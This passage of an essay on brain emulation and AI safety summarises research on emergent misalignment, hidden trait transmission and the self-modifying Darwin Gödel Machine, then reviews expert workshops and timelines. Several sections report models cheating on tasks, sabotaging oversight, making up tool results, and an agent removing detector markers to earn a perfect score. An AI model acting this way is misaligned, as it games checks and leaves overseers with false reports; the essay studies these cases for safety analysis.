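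In a still closer parallel, models learned to cheat on real programming tasks to get a higher score. None of their answers to the 44 questions counted as misaligned, but on other tests they were more deceptive than before and more likely to sabotage oversight. A project that checked its enhanced emulations with only one standard set of questions could miss such a change.

### Signs inside the network and attempts at repair

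Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate patterns called features. People can often tell what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Out of 2.1 million features, the one with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to ordinary GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned copies made them behave better.

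The researchers' explanation is that the original network had already learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A network imitating a villain gives bad advice more easily, so training on bad advice strengthens the whole imitation, including the villain's views on robbery and power.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of a set of training examples was malicious code or bad health advice, the feature became noticeably more active, although behavioral tests still found no misalignment. The tests began to detect it when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code was malicious. One assumption of the toy model of value drift was that tests would miss small changes until they accumulated. Here the tests did miss the early change, but measuring the feature's activity revealed it. Researchers could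 look for similar signs in an emulation, since they could record all of its activity.

However, they would have a harder job than Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who already knew what misconduct they were looking for and whose brief fine-tuning had changed the network only slightly. When Wang's team set aside their tests and compared activity on the training examples alone, the toxic persona still ranked among the 100 features that had increased most. But they needed the tests to show which of those features affected conduct. They also expect that longer training might require other tools, because a catalogue of features made for the original network may not fit a heavily changed one.

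Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of good code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and good health advice cut them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on good code. The health advice had suppressed the broad misconduct without fully undoing the change that caused it. Retraining an emulation to correct its behaviour, instead of restoring a saved copy, could also leave part of the original change in place.

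### Why a narrow change spreads

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained a model to misbehave in only one subject, but they had to penalize it for departing from the original model's answers. Without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned, which fitted the examples better and was more robust to small disturbances.

Engineers enhancing an emulation could apply a similar penalty by rejecting alterations that made it answer differently from an unaltered copy. The penalty would protect only the kinds of conduct they thought to compare. It would also work against the enhancement wherever the new mind was supposed to give a better answer than the old one.

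*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which the result depended on the method of training. In one, they trained only a small set of adjustable numbers and removed the activity pattern for a misaligned persona at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding skill. Removing a random pattern of the same size barely helped. In another, they let training change every weight and pushed the network's activity away from the misaligned persona, which instead raised misaligned answers from about 24% to about 51%.

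One possible explanation is that training compensated for the push, much as a body develops tolerance to a drug, and that the compensation remained when the push stopped. Whatever the reason, a safeguard that worked with one way of altering the network made things worse with another. For example, engineers could not assume that a safeguard tested on simulated drugs would also work when they added neurons.

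In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the internal analysis on four other language models. When they strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned, and adjusting a feature could make a misaligned model behave almost normally again. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. This suggests that practice in giving evil answers matters more than exposure to descriptions of evil.

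The damage also varies by question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how badly the altered model would answer it. An unaltered copy of an emulation might similarly help engineers find the situations in which an altered copy is most likely to go wrong.

Bad behaviour can even pass from one network to another through training material that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining numbers could also become misaligned. An emulation would probably not pick up bad values by reading such a list, since people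 do not learn morals from lists of numbers. The risk would be greater if engineers adjusted one brain model's synapses until its outputs matched those of an enhanced mind, since inspectors might find nothing suspicious in the outputs.

### A program that improved its own tools

Researchers changed those networks by retraining them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes itself. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for a complex program, so the newer system tests its changes instead.

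The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an existing agent as a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses records of its test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own software to make it. The new agent then tries a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive from which any agent may later become a parent.

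After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a programming test called SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise ways to view and edit files, and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best.

The language model inside the agent stayed the same while the agent's software evolved. When the researchers replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved software raised the new model's score from 19% to 59.5%. The gains therefore came mostly from the tools. The equivalent for an emulation would be to write better software for itself while leaving its brain model alone, and the result suggests that a mind can gain a good deal this way.

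The experiment also included two restricted versions. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the work never improved. Progress soon slowed, which is some evidence that each improvement can make the next one easier. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change held back everything after it. In the full system, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. An enhancement project that saved only the top copy of each generation might lose useful intermediate versions like these.

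### A perfect score without the work

The researchers found no harmful behaviour among the agents from the main runs. In a side experiment, however, the search raised its score without doing the task. The language model also sometimes falsely reported running a tool, such as a program that tests code, and made up the results. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' summary of the project, describes a case in which the false results stayed in the agent's working text and led it to conclude that its changes had passed the tests. An enhanced emulation with a faulty memory could make the same mistake when judging its own alterations.

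Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the system to fix this problem. The agent's software recorded markers whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, their detector counted this as a made-up tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for not making up any tool use and one for using its tools.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers from its software, which left the detector with nothing to find although the model could still make things up. The agent's instructions had told it to leave the markers alone, and the researchers had hidden the detector's code from it. The researchers saw this behaviour more often when the code was visible.

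This is the failure described by the formula for evolutionary search, in which test scores stop tracking true ability. A search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded the agent that had partly solved the problem and kept the one that had disabled the test. The researchers found this out by reading the record of changes to the software. An altered emulation would provide only a list of changed synapses, which could not be read in the same way.

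*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent on the results of all its descendants as well as its own. A similar rule in an emulation project could help expose an alteration whose faults appear only several generations later, provided that the project also scored the descendants' conduct. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a job. Inspectors have less time to examine each version of a system that changes while it works.

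### How far the comparison holds

A language model learns from the writing of a huge number of people and can imitate many of them. Much of emergent misalignment may be a switch from one imitated character to another. An emulation would copy one person, whose character developed over decades. People can play roles too, but actors who play criminals do not usually become criminals. The percentages from these experiments therefore cannot be used as estimates for an emulation.

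Language models also have no human values to lose. Developers train them to behave well at a late stage, and behavior learned so late might be easy to undo. But this cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after the same fine-tuning on bad advice. Soligo's finding that the general change fits the examples better than the narrow one may also apply to brains, since a brain that learns from experience might likewise learn the simplest way to get a reward.

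The methods of alteration also differ. Fine-tuning adjusts weights until a network reproduces certain answers, while the engineers of an emulation might enlarge an area of cortex without showing it any examples. Strengthening one feature is a closer match, because it resembles giving a simulated drug that affects one pattern of activity. Experiments of this kind show that a small change to the right feature can greatly alter behavior, at least in a network that has already learned a villainous character it can imitate. None of these experiments added neurons to a capable network and then checked whether its aims had changed.

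Most of them also taught the network something bad on purpose. An enhancement project would instead reward correct answers, and the copies of GPT-4o trained on correct answers stayed well behaved. This is a good reason to doubt that every improvement in ability damages character. But the project would need an exam that only real ability could pass. The models that learned to cheat and the agent that removed its markers both scored well on the measure their trainers had chosen, and an emulated human would be at least as capable of finding a loophole.

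## What experts have judged about emulating a brain first

No experiment can yet show whether emulating a brain before building other kinds of advanced AI would make the world safer, but people who have thought about the question have given their judgements at workshops and in forecasts and essays. They usually compare emulation with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans in most intellectual work. An emulation would fit that definition too, but most of them use the term for AI that does not copy anyone's brain.

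### Three workshops

Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll of participants in a 2009 workshop at the Singularity Summit, a conference about superintelligent AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer entry into AGI. The short abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the wording of the question. The participants seem to have judged how safe AGI would be if emulation came first, not whether emulation could come first or whether anyone should try to make that happen.

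Ten years later, the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on emulation, held a workshop on the same subject. Nobody voted, but *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises interviews with three people, none of whom firmly endorsed emulation as a route to safety. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that study existential risk, doubted that emulation would let humans keep up with AI, and said that little could have kept horses competitive with cars. He also worried about very capable emulations that were not quite human, because giving up some of their humanity might bring other advantages. Ben Goertzel thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred to engineer it. Sandberg wanted dangers to appear early, while an AI was still manageable. His worst case was an AI that worked well until it suddenly became dangerous. An enhanced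 emulation could fail in the same way if its values drifted unnoticed.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a two-day meeting of thirty invited researchers in Oxfordshire. The organisers wanted to know whether faster progress on emulation could reduce the danger from AI. They thought it could only if AGI was not imminent, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that effort did not create new dangers. In an informal survey, participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive, though they tended to find an early date plausible. Some hoped that emulations would help make AI safe, while others feared that learning how people think would speed up AI. Participants also voted on which small projects to fund, and gave first prize to a survey of brain imaging methods.

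People who attend an emulation workshop are not a random sample of experts. Suppose only 10% of AI researchers favour emulating a brain first, but they are twenty times as likely as the rest to attend. They would then make up 69% of the audience, and a bigger audience gathered the same way would be no more representative.

The groups also overlap. Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, spoke at the 2019 workshop and co-chaired the one in 2023. Zanichelli spoke in 2023 and then co-wrote the 2025 report. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Their doubts deserve more weight than their support, because people who have spent years on emulation have little reason to exaggerate its problems.

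### When emulation might become possible

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for whole brain emulation as 2064, meaning he considered it equally likely to arrive before or after that year. The median alone does not show how uncertain he was.

Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, gave his own estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. If researchers first emulate a brain with under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation to cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s. A human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s. Schons doubts that AI will shorten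 the work dramatically, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed.

Speakers at the 2023 workshop differed even more widely. Robert McIntyre, of the company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought a scan of every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Another group proposed a brain model that included non-neuronal cells, and expected to need fifty years to complete it.

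### Why emulation would not last as a stage

Salamon and Shulman argue that the present situation cannot last. They expect it to end in totalitarian rule, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, or human extinction, any of which could be permanent. They argue that a world with emulations would be temporary too, because if human researchers can design AGI, fast emulations of them can design it sooner. Evolutionary search, competition and power-seeking copies could also destabilise it. Emulation would therefore lead either to AGI or to a lasting end to AGI research.

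If they are right, people cannot choose emulation as a permanent alternative to AGI. They can only choose whether to pass through it on the way. Let p be the chance of a good outcome if people build AGI directly, q the chance that the world gets through the emulation stage safely, and r the chance that things go well afterwards. Emulating a brain first improves the odds if

qr > p.

If p is 50% and q is 90%, r has to be above about 56%.

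Salamon gives several reasons why r might be higher than p. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose candidates and design institutions for emulations before the technology existed, which they cannot do for an AGI of unknown design. Operators could also give each well-tested emulation a narrow role. Emulations that could live indefinitely might care more about the distant future, and they might take the next radical change in technology more seriously after seeing one already. Fast copies could also monitor less humanlike AI.

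Another of her reasons is that emulations would speed up along with their computers. Better computers make it easier to build AI by brute force, without understanding it. Yudkowsky jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. But if a new chip doubles the speed of both an emulation and its experiments, the emulation still has the same amount of computing for each second of its own thought. Fast emulations would have a lot of time to think and relatively little computing to experiment with, so they might rely more on theory. This advantage would shrink if their owners used new hardware to run more experiments instead of speeding up the emulations.

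Salamon concludes that emulation would probably improve the odds. She is least certain whether anyone could make it come first.

### One dangerous transition or two

According to Eth, Bostrom's main objection is that AGI built from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation. The world must therefore go through the transition to AGI anyway, and emulating a brain first adds another dangerous one. In the formula, if r is no higher than p, the emulation stage can only make things worse.

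Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that there would be two transitions but expects the first to be fairly mild and to make the second safer. Eth argues that billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world, and that psychologists know how to look for antisocial tendencies in a human mind. Eth also argues that brains tolerate small errors, and that their messy structure would slow any runaway improvement and give people time to intervene. The experience with dopamine agonists is a reason for caution about how well brains tolerate small errors.

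Eth hopes that intelligent, ethical emulations would then work on AGI. Because they would think faster than ordinary people, they could give an AI far more feedback about human values. If such a team could not build a safe AGI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. Eth expects the public to insist on ethical candidates for emulation at first, but admits that in a competitive economy like the one Hanson describes, profit would have more influence on the choice. Hanson's emulations would make fewer mistakes than people today and coordinate better, but the firms that owned them might race towards AGI and neglect safeguards.

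Eth also compares the routes by how closely each AI would resemble a brain. The closer the resemblance, the messier the AI and the harder it is to give it chosen values. Only a very close copy brings human values with it. A graph of expected safety against resemblance would therefore fall gently and then rise steeply, like a J. AGI built from scratch is at the left end and emulation is at the top right. Brain-like AI is at the lowest point between them because it has the brain's messiness without its compassion. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on measurements. If the curve is roughly right, enhancing an emulation until little of the original remains could lower its expected safety towards that of brain-like AI.

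### How partial progress could feed brain-like AI

An attempt to emulate a brain might also stop at that lowest point. As Salamon notes, the better computers, scans and neuroscience that emulation needs would also help people build brain-like AI. Because brain-like AI needs less detail, it could arrive earlier. Let b be the chance that a push for emulation produces brain-like AI first, and n the chance of a good outcome if it does. The push improves the odds if

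(1 − b)qr + bn > p.

If p is 50%, q is 90%, r is 70% and n is 30%, the push helps only when b is below about 39%.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, amounts to an argument that b is very high. Its author thinks a true human emulation would probably be worth the risk, but expects the harm to come earlier. Before anyone could copy a whole brain, they could copy useful parts of it, such as the way its neurons learn. AI developers could use those parts without caring whether the result resembled a person. Solving half the problem could therefore do more harm than solving none of it. The author doubts that a secret project could prevent this, because the work would take too many people too many years. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning would make matters worse, because training can find a method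 that works but isn't the one a human brain uses.

Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, reached a different conclusion at the 2019 workshop. Wiley reports that they thought emulation research might not help AI very much. Wiley suggests this is because an emulation depends on modelling neurons accurately at a low level, and its builders may not need to learn the algorithms that produce intelligence.

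That explanation works only if people can copy a brain without understanding it. A reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, calls such copying totally impractical. Byrnes writes that even the fastest modern computer could not run Pong, a 1972 video game, at normal speed by simulating every transistor in the original machine, so engineers have to work out the game's logic instead.

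Enhancing emulations safely therefore poses a dilemma. Knowing how a brain learns and what produces its motives would make enhancement safer but would also help people build brain-like AI. Copying a brain without that knowledge would give AI developers little help, but nobody would know which changes were safe.

Byrnes thinks that mapping all of a brain's connections, its connectome, largely escapes the dilemma. He believes the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is the part AI developers would want. They can study it in small samples, so they would learn little more from a map of a whole brain. Innate drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, which track such things as loneliness. Researchers characterise only about ten of these groups a year, so three thousand would take 300 years at that rate. A complete connectome would help them decide which groups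 to study first. Byrnes wants this knowledge so that people can give AI humane motives, but it might also help them check whether an enhanced emulation had kept its original motives.

The essay's author replied that the original argument was mainly about projects that aim at a complete emulation. But the author remained suspicious, because people have often justified AI research by saying it would speed up AI a little and improve safety a lot, and the results have been bad. Funders could not tell the good projects from the harmful ones. Byrnes thought funders should judge each project on its merits, but he agreed, without much confidence, that a project described only as "emulation research" would probably do harm.

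Eth had suggested speeding up the development of tiny probes that record activity inside living neurons. Emulation needs these probes more than brain-like AI does, because brain-like AI could substitute its own methods for details that an emulation has to copy. The probes would also help brain-like AI catch up with AI built from scratch, but Eth thought this was less likely to change which came first. Emulation and brain-like AI share so much that they would probably arrive close together, whereas AI built from scratch might come much earlier or much later. A gain of three years can reverse a two-year gap but not a ten-year one, so the probes would not change the order if AI built from scratch were already far ahead.

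### The case that emulation will come too late

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, argues that AI built from scratch is far ahead of brain emulation. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, attributes the memo to the LessWrong user djbinder, who expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The usual estimates for emulating a human brain start in the 2040s. According to djbinder, most of these estimates are for a model with fixed synapses, which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn. An emulation that people could enhance would take longer.

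AGI could do much of the remaining work. Experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting a computer's map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, correcting the map of a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Advanced AI might do this at almost no cost, but it could not make tissue grow or react much faster. The table gives djbinder's estimates of the time needed if AGI arrived tomorrow.

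| Step | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on at least one mouse | 2–4 months | Each round of scanning and correction takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks |

Each step largely has to wait for the one before. djbinder estimates that the steps would take about six months in total if almost everything works the first time, but thinks they could easily take more than a year. Scanning a brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as scanning it in a year. The first step is especially important for safety because if the rules for changing synapses were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after long-term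 drug use, with altered emotions, learning and personality.

The first emulations would also be slow and expensive. In djbinder's central estimate, each needs the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and costs $40,000 an hour. The program updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, so at N times human speed the chips have

100/N microseconds

for each update. Calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 microseconds. Five times human speed allows 20 microseconds, which is enough, but ten times allows only 10. Adding chips would help up to a point, but at 100 times human speed each update would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return.

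On such hardware, Salamon's four-year lead would give emulations about 20 subjective years instead of 4,000. An evolutionary search with fifty generations of one subjective year each would take ten years instead of 18 days. Testing a thousand copies at once would require 20 million chips, half of the world's expected stock at the end of 2026. Chips designed for brain models might be much faster, but someone would have to develop them first.

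djbinder also doubts that an emulation would be a better starting point for superintelligence than an AI. Small chemical changes already affect personality, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. Its effects would probably be harder to interpret in a brain than in a system whose architecture people control. The evidence from altered living brains supports the first part of this argument. The comparison with AI is less certain, given the emergent misalignment of GPT-4o.

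Emulation might still matter, in djbinder's view, if governments paused AGI development worldwide. Suppose that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that an emulation takes T months to build, and that earlier research saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is about

hΔe^(−hT),

where e is about 2.718. This is highest when the pause lasts T months on average, and then equals Δ/(eT). djbinder thinks that spending $100 million before AGI arrives would save about 0.3 months out of 12, which gives a chance of 0.9% at most. The memo also assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if so, a 10% chance that a pause would be politically possible. Together these make 1%, so djbinder concludes that the money would probably be better spent elsewhere.

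The two 10% figures are guesses, and djbinder made the rough calculations with help from the AI model Claude. The argument that AGI will arrive before emulation does not depend on those guesses. It would fail if AGI took several decades longer than djbinder expects, or if governments and companies spent as much on emulation as they now spend on AI. djbinder thinks such spending could make emulation arrive sooner but is unlikely before AGI arrives.

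### If superintelligent AI comes first

A trustworthy superintelligent AI could build emulations and make enhancing them much safer. It might understand brains well enough to predict how a change would affect someone's values, which human experimenters cannot do. It could also prevent a race between projects, so that a person could accept one small enhancement and live with it for years before deciding whether to have another. But the world would already have a safe superintelligence, so people would enhance emulations for their own reasons, not to make AI safe.

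If the AI were not trustworthy, people could not trust the emulations it built either. It would interpret the scans and estimate whatever they had missed, and nobody could check trillions of synapses. If an emulation were a little too obedient, that might look like an ordinary copying error. If people then asked the emulation whether the AI was safe, they would in effect be getting the AI's own answer.

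Salamon raises an intermediate possibility, in which people first build an AGI that they can only partly control. They might use it for limited scientific work, such as tracing neurons and fitting models, and check the results on animals before scanning a person. The resulting emulations could then help design a more advanced AGI. On djbinder's estimates, people would have to stop improving their AI for at least six months, and probably for more than a year, before the first emulation was ready. They would have to wait much longer if they also wanted to enhance the emulation carefully. Meanwhile, the AI would be cheaper to run and easier to improve than an emulation, so rivals would be tempted not to wait.
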